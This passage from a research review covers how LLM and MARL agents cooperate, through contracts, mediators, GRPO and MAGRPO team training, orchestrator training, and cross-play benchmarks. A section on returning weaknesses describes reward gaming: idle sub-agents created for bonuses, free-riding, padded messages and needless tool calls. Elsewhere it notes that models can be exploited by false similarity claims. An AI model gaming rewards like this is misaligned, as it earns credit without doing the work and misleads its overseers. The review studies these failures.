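| New partners, with a longer chain of records | 0.23 | not measured |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose both players sign a contract that requires a lone defector to give the cooperator 2 points. The defector then ends up with 1 point and the cooperator with 2. Even a completely selfish agent now does better by cooperating, whatever its partner does.

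A mediator plays for anyone who delegates to it. It might cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does, so an agent risks nothing by delegating. The models had to write the contracts and mediators themselves and vote on them. In most games, the players unanimously approved at least one proposal 70% to 90% of the time.

These results support the reply that norms and institutions together may be enough, and suggest that the norms needn't be strong. Competition between models reduced cooperation when there was no mechanism and increased it when there was one. The models' written reasoning mostly justified cooperation as the way to earn more.

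The weakest results came from the mechanism closest to how strangers meet online, in which partners changed every round. Models defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had just defected, but they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. Giving the models more information about past partners made the results slightly worse.

Contracts and mediators worked better, but they depend on someone enforcing the payments and on the mediator keeping its promise. Contracts also divided the gains unevenly. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have received under full cooperation, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. The agents in this study weren't trained to exploit the system. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) studies a simulated marketplace with sanctions,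 a judicial process, and attackers whose prompts were optimised to exploit it.

### Telling agents that they are alike

A simpler approach is to tell agents how similar they are. If two copies of a model will make the same choice, they can only both cooperate or both defect, and cooperating gives each a higher payoff. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) extends this to partial similarity. Suppose both players plan to defect, but if the agent switched to cooperation, its partner would also switch with probability $b$. With the payoffs above, the agent gets $2b$ on average by switching and 1 by defecting, so it should switch if $b > 1/2$.

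Critics of this reasoning reply that an agent should defect however similar its partner is, because its choice doesn't cause its partner's choice. Language models also differ on the question. Without a similarity score, eight of nine models defected essentially every time. As the stated score rose from 0% to 100%, six of them switched from always defecting to always cooperating, completing the switch at a score between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, its highest rate, but never cooperated at 100%.

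When Kundu and colleagues computed real similarity scores from models' answers to questions about morality or personality, the models recovered about 72% of the possible gain from cooperation, roughly as much as with a mediator. But the models' behavior depended little on what the score measured. Gemini and Claude responded to the score even when the prompt said it came from coin tosses or die rolls. An agent could therefore exploit them just by claiming a high similarity score and then defecting.

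## What changes when language-model agents are themselves trained together on a reward?

Language models trained to maximize their own points in a social dilemma became greedy. If all the agents share one reward, none can gain at the others' expense, and the remaining problem is how to work well together. Training might then correct faults that prompting left in place, such as failing to act on a known team goal. It might also bring back the faults of MARL agents, such as private conventions and reward gaming (earning high scores in ways the designer didn't intend).

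### How GRPO works

Much of this work builds on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method for training a single language model. The model writes a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt, and a program or another model scores each one. The advantage of answer $g$ is its score minus the group's average:

$$A^{(g)} = r^{(g)} - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G} r^{(k)}.$$

The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model answers a maths question four times and only the first answer is right. The scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and subtracting their average of 0.25 gives advantages of 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Many versions also divide the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

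GRPO uses the group average where MAPPO uses a critic. A critic for a language model would usually be a second large network, so leaving it out saves a good deal of memory.

### One reward for several writers

*LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) extends this method to teams as MAGRPO. It models the team's task as a Dec-POMDP in which an agent's observation is its prompt and its action is a whole written response.

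Each agent has its own weights and writes $G$ responses to its own prompt. The training program combines the agents' first responses into one joint answer, their second responses into another, and so on. Each joint answer receives a single reward. If the task has several turns, $R_t^{(g)}$ is the sum of the rewards from turn $t$ to the end, and the advantage is

$$A_t^{(g)} = R_t^{(g)} - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G} R_t^{(k)}.$$

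Agent $i$ then changes its weights $\theta_i$ to increase

$$J(\theta_i) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} A_t^{(g)} \log \pi_{\theta_i}\big(a_{i,t}^{(g)} \mid h_{i,t}^{(g)}\big)\right],$$

where $a_{i,t}^{(g)}$ is its own response and $h_{i,t}^{(g)}$ its own history. The advantage has no subscript $i$ because it is the same for every agent.

Suppose one agent writes a helper function and another writes the main function that calls it. They make four attempts, which earn 4, 3, 1 and 0 points. Subtracting the average of 2 gives advantages of 2, 1, −1 and −2. In the last attempt, the helper function was correct but the main function passed it the wrong input. Both agents still receive −2, so the update discourages the good helper function along with the bad call, which is the credit-assignment problem again. Over many groups of attempts, good helper functions should appear more often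 in successful attempts, which corrects the mistake on average. COMA instead estimates a separate advantage for each agent.

MAGRPO is a form of centralised training because its updates use a joint reward, though each agent later acts on its own prompt. Liu and colleagues avoided central critics and mixing networks because these don't scale well to the enormous number of texts an agent could read or write.

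### Training two agents to write

In the first experiment, two copies of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, summarised Reddit posts. One wrote a short summary and the other a detailed one. In a second task, the agents expanded the abstract of a research paper into an introduction, with one covering the background and the other the methods and experiments. The agents didn't see each other's text.

The reward had three parts. The first checked the lengths of the two texts and the ratio of those lengths, the second measured how many words the texts shared, and the third gave credit for transition words such as "however", with diminishing returns. The table gives total reward as a percentage of the maximum. The single model was Qwen3-4B, roughly the size of the two agents combined.

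| Method | Summaries | Introductions | Seconds per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, prompted | 36.7 | 44.9 | 6.5–6.6 |
| Two agents in parallel, prompted | 23.2 | 59.6 | 2.1 |
| One agent after the other, prompted | 21.7 | 87.7 | 4.3 |
| One round of discussion, prompted | 22.3 | 76.6 | 4.3 |
| Two agents trained with MAGRPO | 94.5 | 93.1 | 2.1 |

The trained agents were about three times as fast as the single model, but so were the untrained agents that worked in parallel, so the speed came from running two small models at once. Training improved the score, mostly in the summaries, where the agents learned to write texts of suitably different lengths. They scored 98.7% for structure, against 25.9% for the untrained parallel pair.

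These results show that MAGRPO can raise a joint reward, but they are weak evidence of the quality of the writing. None of the three measures compares the text with the original post or abstract, so two agents that wrote about a different subject could earn the same score if the lengths, shared words and transition words were right. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the measures are simple approximations.

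### Training two agents to program

The coding experiment had a better reward, because a program can run the code. Two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B wrote a Python function together, one supplying a helper function and the other the main function. The reward depended first on whether both functions were present, then on whether the syntax was valid, and then on how many tests the code passed. An attempt earned a final bonus if its main function used the helper properly. Each level counted only if the attempt had met the requirements of the earlier levels.

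The problems came from HumanEval, a standard set of 164 programming exercises, and CoopHumanEval, a new set of exercises that are easier to divide. In the multi-turn version, the agents revised their code after software checked and ran it. The table shows test scores and cooperation bonuses as percentages.

| Method | HumanEval tests | CoopHumanEval tests | HumanEval bonus | CoopHumanEval bonus |
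|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single 7B model, prompted | 64.8 | 63.4 | – | – |
| Single 7B model, trained | 65.6 | 66.7 | – | – |
| Two agents in parallel, prompted | 42.5 | 40.1 | 22.7 | 24.0 |
| One agent after the other, prompted | 56.4 | 55.2 | 35.1 | 35.2 |
| One round of discussion, prompted | 41.2 | 41.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| MAGRPO, one turn | 61.6 | 71.2 | 83.4 | 83.7 |
| MAGRPO, several turns | 68.4 | 75.0 | 84.9 | 86.3 |

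The fairest comparison is between the prompted parallel pair and the pair trained with single-turn MAGRPO, because in both pairs the agents wrote without seeing each other's code. Training raised the test score by 19 points on HumanEval and by 31 on CoopHumanEval. The main agent evidently became much better at anticipating what its helper would write.

The case for using two agents at all is weaker. On HumanEval, the single untrained 7-billion-parameter model passed more tests than the pair trained for one turn. That pair passed more tests on CoopHumanEval, but Liu and colleagues built that set from problems that suit cooperation. The pair trained over multiple turns did best on both sets, but it had the help of error reports that the single model didn't get.

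An earlier version of the study, by Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), used a smaller single model, with 3 billion parameters, and measured the chance that at least one of several attempts would succeed. With one attempt at a HumanEval problem, the pair trained for one turn succeeded 54.8% of the time, compared with 45.1% for the trained single model. With ten attempts, the success rates were 71.6% and 70.9%. Joint training thus made success on the first attempt more likely but hardly increased the chance that at least one of ten attempts would succeed.

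The earlier version also tested why a second turn helps. Agents that saw only their previous responses did about as well on the second turn as on the first, but they improved when Claude Sonnet 4, a much stronger model, suggested specific edits. Some of the multi-turn gain in that version therefore depended on Claude Sonnet 4's edits.

### Learning Hanabi from rated moves

Language models can also be trained for teamwork without joint play. In their Hanabi study, Ramesh and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on the recorded games of stronger models. They published two collections, one of 1,520 games with the players' prompts and responses and one of 560 games in which a language model also rated every legal move from −1 to 1.

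Training the model to imitate o3 and Grok-3-mini raised its score by about 21%. A second, separate experiment used GRPO on about 6,000 positions from o3's games. The model proposed moves 16 times for each position, and the recorded ratings supplied the reward. With the Sherlock scaffold, which lists each card's possible identities, its average score rose by 7.5 points, or 156%, which implies an increase from about 4.8 to 12.3 out of 25. With Mycroft, where the model must keep its own notes, it gained 6.6 points, from about 1.7 to 8.3. In both cases the trained model came within about 3 points of o4-mini, and with Sherlock it beat GPT-4.1 by 4.2 points.

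Rated moves teach more than imitation because they also give information about the moves that o3 rejected. But this was not multi-agent training in the usual sense, because the model saw one recorded position at a time and no partner answered its move. Non-stationarity wasn't a problem because partners couldn't change during training, and shared credit wasn't a problem because each move had its own rating. Without a live partner, though, the model couldn't discover a better way of playing with one than the ratings already favoured. Ramesh and colleagues suggest continuing with live self-play and letting the rating model see the player's hidden cards.

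The training also helped in a different cooperative game. Ten copies of the model each propose a whole number, and the ten numbers must add up to a hidden target. The players don't know how many others there are or what the others guessed. They learn only whether the total was too high or too low, and have 50 rounds to find the target. If all ten make a large correction at once, the total overshoots. Training raised the share of games won from 61% to 73% in one set of 200 games and from 60.5% to 71.5% in a second set.

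These gains are too large to be chance alone, but they may not come from better reasoning about partners. The same training raised the model's accuracy on questions about the order of events in very long texts from 37.2% to 43.6%, and made it slightly better at following instructions. An agent that remembers earlier rounds and follows the required format would probably do better in the guessing game too.

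### When does a team need fewer examples?

Splitting a task among several agents might make it easier to learn, because each agent has less to master. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?* analyses this for a response divided into $K$ parts, each written by a different agent. Let $d$ be the number of adjustable parameters in a single agent that writes the whole response, $d_i$ the number in agent $i$ of the team, and $\varepsilon$ the permitted shortfall from the best possible reward. Without constants and logarithms, the upper bounds on the number of training examples are:

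$$N_{\text{single}} \sim \frac{d}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad N_{\text{independent}} \sim \frac{\max_i d_i}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad N_{\text{dependent}} \sim \frac{K^2\sum_i d_i}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

If the parts are independent, all the agents can learn from the same examples at once, and the hardest part determines how many they need. Four agents, each a quarter the size of the single agent, would need about a quarter as many examples. If each part depends on the earlier ones, mistakes carry forward, and the proof requires each agent to be $K$ times as accurate, which multiplies the number of examples by $K^2$. For the same four agents, the bound on the number of examples is 16 times that of the single agent. The team keeps its advantage only if all four agents together have at most a sixteenth of the single agent's parameters.

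A designer could also treat dependent parts as independent and accept an imperfect reward. Let $\alpha$ be the largest difference between this reward and the true one. The denominator from the independent case then becomes $(\varepsilon - 2\alpha)^2$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.02$, the team needs about 2.8 times as many examples as before. For four equal agents, that is still about 70% of what the single agent needs. With $\alpha = 0.03$, the team needs more than the single agent, and once $\alpha$ reaches 0.05, the theorem gives no guarantee for any number of examples.

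These are upper bounds, so a larger one doesn't prove that a team needs more examples. But the paper's experiments, which used artificial prediction tasks and school maths problems with Qwen2.5-1.5B, are consistent with the bounds. Several agents learned faster than a single agent when the task was a set of unrelated questions, but more slowly when one agent had to plan a solution and the next had to carry it out. The difference grew with the number of agents.

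By this classification, the helper and main functions are dependent parts. Liu and colleagues didn't compare how many examples the pair and the single model needed, so their results don't test the theory.

### Training only the orchestrator

The Chinese company Moonshot applied reinforcement learning to a much larger team. Kimi's announcement of the K2.5 model describes an *orchestrator* that can create up to 100 sub-agents, with no roles fixed in advance, and run them through up to 1,500 coordinated steps. It decides how to divide a task, gives each part to a sub-agent and combines the results.

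According to Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), training updates only the orchestrator, while the sub-agents' weights stay frozen and their actions don't enter the training objective. This makes the problem single-agent reinforcement learning, because the sub-agents don't change while the orchestrator learns. It also removes the need to decide how much credit each sub-agent deserves. According to InfoQ (2026), the problems that Moonshot wanted to solve included unstable training, unclear credit and "serial collapse", in which the orchestrator stops delegating and uses just one agent.

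Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, gives the orchestrator's reward as

$$r = r_{\text{perf}} + \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}}.$$

The first term rewards success at the task. The second rewards parallel work, which counters serial collapse but could also encourage an orchestrator to create sub-agents with nothing useful to do. The third adds reward when sub-agents finish their assigned work. Moonshot lowers both $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero during training, so by the end only task success is rewarded. Designers of Overcooked agents phase out the bonuses for onions and plates for the same reason.

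Running more agents in parallel doesn't always save more time. *SwarmBench* (2026) measures the average number of sub-agents running at once and the gain in speed, which is the time their work would take one after another divided by the time the team takes. A team that finishes 60 minutes of work in 20 has a gain of 3. Kimi K2.5 ran the most sub-agents at once, but its gain was no higher than that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. K2.5 is no longer Moonshot's leading model. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Moonshot released K3 in July 2026 and K3.1 Pro in October.

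Moonshot's public documents leave out too much about its training methods and data for others to reproduce the result. They also don't separate the effect of the orchestrator's training from other improvements to the model. Zhang notes that OpenAI and Anthropic describe products that run several agents in parallel but don't disclose whether they train models specifically to coordinate.

Training on long runs takes a lot of compute. Moonshot says its later K2.6 model can coordinate 300 sub-agents over 4,000 steps. GRPO with eight attempts per task would need up to 32,000 steps to learn from one such task. The learning signal is also weak if all the decisions in a run share one final reward, since most of them had little effect on the result. Zhang finds that academic methods mostly train on runs of 10 to 100 steps and warns that their success at assigning credit may not carry over to runs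 of thousands of steps. In a collection of 84 works up to May 2026, Zhang found no method that used reinforcement learning to teach an orchestrator when to stop.

### Language models that write the reward

A language model can also help train MARL agents without being one of them. A designer describes the desired behaviour in words, the model writes a reward function as a program, and ordinary MARL agents train on it. These agents don't need a language model when they act, so each move still takes little compute.

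Su, Sun and Yu (2026) argue in *The End of Reward Engineering* that language models will make hand-written rewards obsolete. Their main evidence is EUREKA, a system in which GPT-4 reads a simulator's code, writes a reward and revises it based on the training results. Its rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 robotics tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. Another system, CARD, uses a language model to judge whether the resulting behaviour matches the goal, which avoids a full training run after every revision.

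This evidence comes mainly from single agents, as Su and colleagues acknowledge. For teams, they propose five experiments but report no results, so the paper's title states a result that nobody has yet shown for multi-agent coordination. One experiment would compare rewards from language models and from experts on cooperative tasks. Another would add two agents to a team of four halfway through training and measure how quickly the team recovers. The others would test transfer to new tasks, teams of up to 50 agents, and whether people can predict behaviour better from a written goal than from reward code.

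Agents trained on rewards written by language models may also coordinate poorly with unfamiliar partners. Su and colleagues point out that an instruction such as "agents should cooperate" has many readings, and that different language models may turn it into quite different rewards. Experiments by Powell and colleagues showed that agents trained on the same task with different bonuses can work together badly. Two designers could therefore start from the same instruction and still produce incompatible agents, because the agents learn only from the reward code.

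### Keeping the lessons as text

In a third mixture of the two approaches, agents practise together but store what they learn as text instead of changing their weights. Zhang lists LangMARL as an example and describes it as credit assignment in "language space". After a failed game of Overcooked, for instance, one cook's prompt for the next game could include a comment that it had blocked the serving area while its partner held a soup. Training on a numerical advantage instead could only make the whole sequence of moves less likely.

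The Overcooked program that GPT-4o revised after each round of practice games also improved in this way. Text works with commercial models whose weights are unavailable, and people can read and correct it. A team could also give its conventions to a newcomer, which is hard to do when they exist only in network weights. But the written comment may be wrong about which agent was at fault, and a growing list of lessons takes up space in every prompt. LangMARL also combines team rewards with individual rewards, so someone still has to decide how to weight them.

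### Do the old weaknesses return?

Reward gaming returns, and Zhang describes five forms that suit language models. An orchestrator may create idle sub-agents to earn a bonus for parallel work. An agent may contribute nothing and still share the team's reward. Agents may write longer messages because a judge scores the messages, or call tools needlessly because each successful call earns points. A judge built from the same family of models as the agents may come to share their errors, so its scores no longer reveal them.

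The coding experiment shows a mild case of this problem. Some HumanEval problems, such as finding the length of a string, are too simple to divide sensibly. Liu and colleagues found that these problems led training towards empty cooperation, where the main function merely wrapped the helper. The bonus for using the helper probably encouraged this. They built CoopHumanEval partly to avoid it, but removing unsuitable problems corrects the training data without changing the incentive.

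Private conventions are a plausible risk, though none of these studies shows one. Suppose a problem asks for the prime factors of a number. The helper could return them with or without repeats, and either choice works if the main function is written for it. Both choices earn the same joint reward, as with the nine equal levers, so separate training runs could settle on different ones. Language models start with shared habits of naming and programming, which should make some choices more likely than others. But Liu and colleagues left out the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, to encourage larger changes, and this may weaken the habits that independently trained agents would otherwise share.

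Freezing the sub-agents makes it less likely that they and the orchestrator will develop a private code, because the sub-agents can't learn special meanings for the orchestrator's instructions. The orchestrator can still adapt to their particular strengths and mistakes. This could matter for K2.6, which includes an early version of a feature for coordinating agents from different companies.

There is little evidence from cross-play, the direct test, in which agents are paired with partners they didn't train with. Ramesh and colleagues mixed two models in Hanabi, but neither had received their training, and their trained model played only with copies of itself. Moonshot's published results don't include an orchestrator paired with sub-agents it hadn't trained with. The study of Advantage Alignment did pair trained language models with differently trained ones, but in social dilemmas, where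 the main danger was exploitation.

In their main experiments, Liu and colleagues also kept each agent with its training partner. They averaged their results over ten runs. If each run produced one helper and one main agent, swapping partners between runs would give 90 new pairs to test without further training.

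## How should cooperation be tested?

A high team score is evidence of coordination only if the game requires coordination, and several popular benchmarks require less of it than researchers assumed. A test designer also has to choose partners and baselines and decide how many games to run. Choices that suit MARL agents may not suit prompted language models.

### Where the gap in Overcooked comes from

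*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons why agents may score lower in cross-play than in self-play. Training may have produced poor policies, good policies may fail in situations that never came up in training, or the partners may follow incompatible conventions. Only incompatible conventions are a coordination problem in the strict sense.

Their Button Game, a variant of Cat & Dog, shows how a failure caused by unfamiliar situations can look like a coordination problem. Alice sees the animal and presses one of several buttons. Whichever she presses, an even-numbered bulb lights up for one animal and an odd-numbered bulb for the other, so Bob can name the animal whatever Alice's habits are. Yet when ten pairs were trained by independent Q-learning, agents failed with partners from other pairs, because each Bob had learned only the bulbs that his own Alice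 lit. A Bob who had trained with an Alice pressing buttons at random scored perfectly with all ten Alices.

Much of the gap in the original Overcooked has the same cause. In each kitchen, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents by ordinary self-play and ten more by self-play that started from unusual states. They collected these states by pairing the agents with one another and saving every tenth state. No two agents trained together, so they couldn't develop shared conventions.

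| Kitchen | Ordinary: self-play | Ordinary: cross-play | Varied starts: self-play | Varied starts: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that the original game is unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination. The evidence for this is strong in Forced Coordination, where the gap almost disappeared, and in the two kitchens that never had one. But gaps of 71 points in Coordination Ring and 44 in Counter Circuit remained, so conventions may still matter there. The saved states also came from games among the same ten agents that were later tested together, so each agent had already practiced in the situations its future partners tended to create.

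OvercookedV2 adds private information, because only a cook near a sign can read which recipe to make. The new kitchens come in three groups. In the first, the cook at the sign can give up some reward to show the recipe to the other cook, much as Alice can give up some reward to remove the wall. In the second, the cooks learn only whether a delivery was correct, so strangers have to work out a convention by trial and error. In the third, a cook can infer the recipe only from what its partner puts in the pot.

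Varied practice is not enough to make agents cooperate well with strangers in these kitchens. In the simplest kitchen with a button that deducts points when pressed, self-play agents scored 154 with familiar partners and −55 with strangers. Training from varied starting states raised the score with strangers to −17, and other-play raised it to 4.

### How often do simple reactive policies suffice?

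In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (2026), Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues trained agents on 37 scenarios from widely used benchmarks, using MAPPO and independent PPO with ten seeds. They compared networks with memory to *reactive* networks, which see only the current observation. Memory reliably raised the score in 16 scenarios. They found no reliable advantage in the other 21, even though the trained agents' actions always depended to some extent on the past.

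The study has six diagnostics. One is this difference in scores, and two measure how strongly an agent's actions depend on its history and on its current observation. The other three concern the team. They use conditional mutual information, $I(X;Y \mid Z)$, which is how much $X$ reveals about $Y$ to someone who already knows $Z$:

- *Private information flow*, $I(h_i; a_j \mid h_j)$, asks whether agent $i$'s history helps predict agent $j$'s action, beyond what $j$'s own history reveals.
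- *Action coupling*, $I(a_i; a_j \mid o_i, o_j)$, asks whether simultaneous actions are linked in ways that the current observations don't explain.
- *Directed action information* asks whether one agent's past helps predict the other's next action, averaged over the game.

Such estimates are rarely exactly zero, so Tessera and colleagues shuffled the order of each agent's actions and counted a result only if the real games gave a higher value than the shuffled ones.

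| Benchmark | Memory helps | Private information flow | Action coupling | Directed action information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small particle games (MPE) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| StarCraft-style battles | 12 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Simulated robots | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Hanabi | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Overcooked | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
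| OvercookedV2 | 0 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 11 of 11 |

The particle games are the only benchmark in which every scenario passed all four tests. In one of these games, a speaker that can't move sees which landmark is the goal and has to guide a listener to it over a narrow message channel.

These results describe what the trained agents did, which may differ from what a game requires. Tessera and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithms used memory poorly in Hanabi, so a better algorithm might have benefited from memory. The agents in OvercookedV2 had trained together, and familiar partners may not have to remember anything, because a signal such as an onion on the counter is visible when the partner needs it. Strangers would have to remember what earlier signals turned out to mean.

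The figures for private information flow need particular caution. An agent in a Dec-POMDP chooses its action from its own history alone. Once that full history is known, a teammate's history can't improve a prediction of the action, so the true value is zero. Positive values must come from approximations in the calculation, which replaces the full history with a network's internal memory or a short window and uses a limited sample. The measure may still detect something real, since it was positive in far more kitchens after OvercookedV2 added hidden information.

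The score comparison is easier to interpret and also works for language models. A researcher can delete the record of earlier moves from a text agent's prompt. If the score doesn't change, the game isn't testing how well the agent learns from its partner's behaviour.

### Is emergent coordination more than anecdote?

Researchers often say that coordination *emerges* among language models, meaning that the group does something its members wouldn't do alone. In *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) examined more than 60 papers that mention such behaviour. Only a few defined a way to measure it. Most described the most notable events in a simulation, which La Malfa and colleagues' slides describe as anecdote rather than science.

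In one well-known simulation, the language-model residents of a small town organised a Valentine's Day party. An account of the party isn't enough to tell whether it was a real group achievement or one suggestion spreading among copies of a model trained on thousands of descriptions of such parties.

La Malfa and colleagues consider the reply that biologists recognise flocks, and economists recognise market crashes, by observing them. *Agentic Large Language Models* adds that language models interact in ordinary language, so researchers can read the intermediate steps. *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* (2026) proposes studying how a model's trained tendencies combine with its social situation to produce group behaviour. These are good reasons to begin with observation, but a claim of coordination still requires comparing what the agents did with what uncoordinated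 agents would have done.

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, makes such a comparison. The task is the guessing game in which ten agents each propose a number and the sum must match a hidden target. Riedl ran 600 groups of GPT-4.1 agents. A third received a plain prompt, a third received invented personalities, and a third received personalities and an instruction to think about what the others might do. One measure is

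$$S = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) - \sum_{k} I(x_{k,t}; V_{t+1}),$$

where $V_t$ is the group's error in round $t$ and $x_{k,t}$ is agent $k$'s guess, adjusted for the target. If $S$ is positive, the group's error predicts the next error better than the separate predictions from each guess do when added together. Riedl compared the results with data in which the agents' identities or the timing of their guesses had been shuffled.

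Riedl's measure of emergence was above its baseline under all three prompts. Only about 3.5% of the groups individually passed the usual 5% significance threshold, fewer than chance would produce, so the evidence comes from combining many groups. Groups told to think about the others developed more distinct roles and a more stable joint pattern, but they didn't win significantly more often. The method addresses the complaint that nobody measures emergence, but a team can evidently become more organised by this measure without performing better.

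### Reading a cross-play matrix

The usual test of coordination with strangers is a *cross-play matrix*, a table of scores for every pairing of agents. Suppose three independently trained agents, A, B and C, play a two-player game. The row gives the agent in the first role and the column the agent in the second.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 20 | 4 | 6 |
| **B** | 2 | 18 | 10 |
| **C** | 8 | 6 | 22 |

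For $n$ agents and scores $X_{ij}$, the self-play score is the average of the diagonal and the cross-play score is the average of everything else:

$$SP = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i X_{ii}, \qquad XP = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} X_{ij}.$$

Here $SP = (20+18+22)/3 = 20$ and $XP = (4+6+2+10+8+6)/6 = 6$, so the gap is 14 points. Now consider three agents trained by another method:

| | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|
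| **D** | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| **E** | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| **F** | 5 | 5 | 4 |

These agents score 5 in self-play and 4.5 in cross-play. The gap is only half a point because their self-play score is already low, but they still do worse with unfamiliar partners than A, B and C do.

In one of the OvercookedV2 kitchens where the partner's cooking is the only clue, agents trained by Fictitious Co-Play scored 22 in self-play and 1 in cross-play, while ordinary self-play agents scored 172 and 36. Ranking the methods by the gap between the two scores would favour Fictitious Co-Play, although its agents scored far lower in both settings. A study should therefore report the cross-play score itself and use the gap to show how many points agents lose between self-play and cross-play.

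An average cross-play score can also hide differences between pairs. An average of 6 could mean that every pair scores 6, or that half the pairs score 12 and the rest score 0. In the second case, the agents have probably split into groups with different conventions, and the full matrix of pairwise scores would show those groups.

For MARL agents, each row of the matrix is normally one training run. For language-model agents, a row could be a different model, prompt, scaffold or program, and each choice tests a different kind of independence. Two copies of a language-model agent with the same prompt are not very independent. For both types of agent, the matrix covers only the partners that the researchers included.

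### Partners that the designers hold back

Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent games from DeepMind, tests agents with unfamiliar partners. The protocol in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) allows researchers to train agents in a game's physical environment, the *substrate*, but not with the *background population* of agents used in the test. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the suite to more than 50 substrates and 250 test scenarios.

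In *resident* mode, the agents under test are the majority, which can show whether a cooperative group keeps cooperating when a few selfish strangers join. In *visitor* mode, they are the minority, which can show whether a newcomer adopts the local customs. The main score is the average return of the tested agents alone, so an agent could score well by exploiting generous partners. Agapiou and colleagues therefore suggest also recording the effect on the background population's returns and how equally its members share them, and a test of cooperation needs these figures as much as the main score.

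Normalised scores also need careful interpretation. According to *Beyond the high score* (2025), a normalised score of 1 in contest results matches the best baseline agent and 0 matches the worst. A score of 1.2 therefore means that an agent beat the earlier agents used as baselines, which may all have played badly.

The protocol suits MARL agents because it changes their partners but keeps the environment familiar. A prompted language model has never practised in that environment, so a low score could come from trouble with the map, the controls or the partners. Giving the model the rules and some solo practice games first would make the comparison fairer.

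### Human partners and their stand-ins

Testing an agent with people is the most direct way to find out whether it can work with them, but it is slow and expensive. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), two AI agents did better than human experts at playing Hanabi with a varied group of strangers. There were few games in each group, and the margins of error were large. Still, the result suggests that human performance may not be a ceiling, since experts also struggle with partners they don't know.

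Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, replace the people with *human proxies*. They trained networks to imitate players in 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player Hanabi games from an online site. Networks trained only by imitation were brittle, and the three-player ones lost all their lives in about 71% of games. Further training with reinforcement learning, which penalized departures from the imitated play, reduced this to 0.3%. The proxies predicted a person's exact move 63% of the time in two-player games and about 43% in three-player games.

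Entrants register in advance and get one run of 1,000 games. The proxies stay on the organisers' server, so nobody can train against them. The table shows average scores out of 25, and a team that loses its last life scores zero.

| Agent | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.0 | not tested |
| Trained with a human imitator | 19.4 | 11.9 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.0 | 11.6 |
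| Other-play | 13.9 | 12.9 |
| Self-play with PPO | 10.2 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.4 | 14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the players' conventions | 9.9 | 14.6 |
| Human proxies together | 22.8 | 20.9 |

DeepSeek-R1, a prompted model from early 2025, played only 100 games in each condition. It scored zero in at least half of its two-player games. In three-player games, it had the highest average score of any entrant, but its lead over the best trained agent, which scored 14.0, was small enough to be due to chance.

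The challenge also tests how well agents predict human moves, but their accuracy was a poor guide to how well they played with the proxies. An agent trained only to imitate the small public set of games predicted two-player moves better than the off-belief agent, yet it scored 2.1 with the proxies, while the off-belief agent scored 21.0.

All the recorded players used a family of conventions popular on one website, so a good score doesn't show that an agent can play with beginners. Dizdarević and colleagues haven't yet compared the proxies with people in live games. For a MARL agent, the challenge tests whether training without the proxies produced a style of play they can follow. For a language model, the result depends on how much the prompt reveals. If the model knows the conventions, a good score shows that it can apply them, but not that it can work them out.

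### A contest in ordinary language

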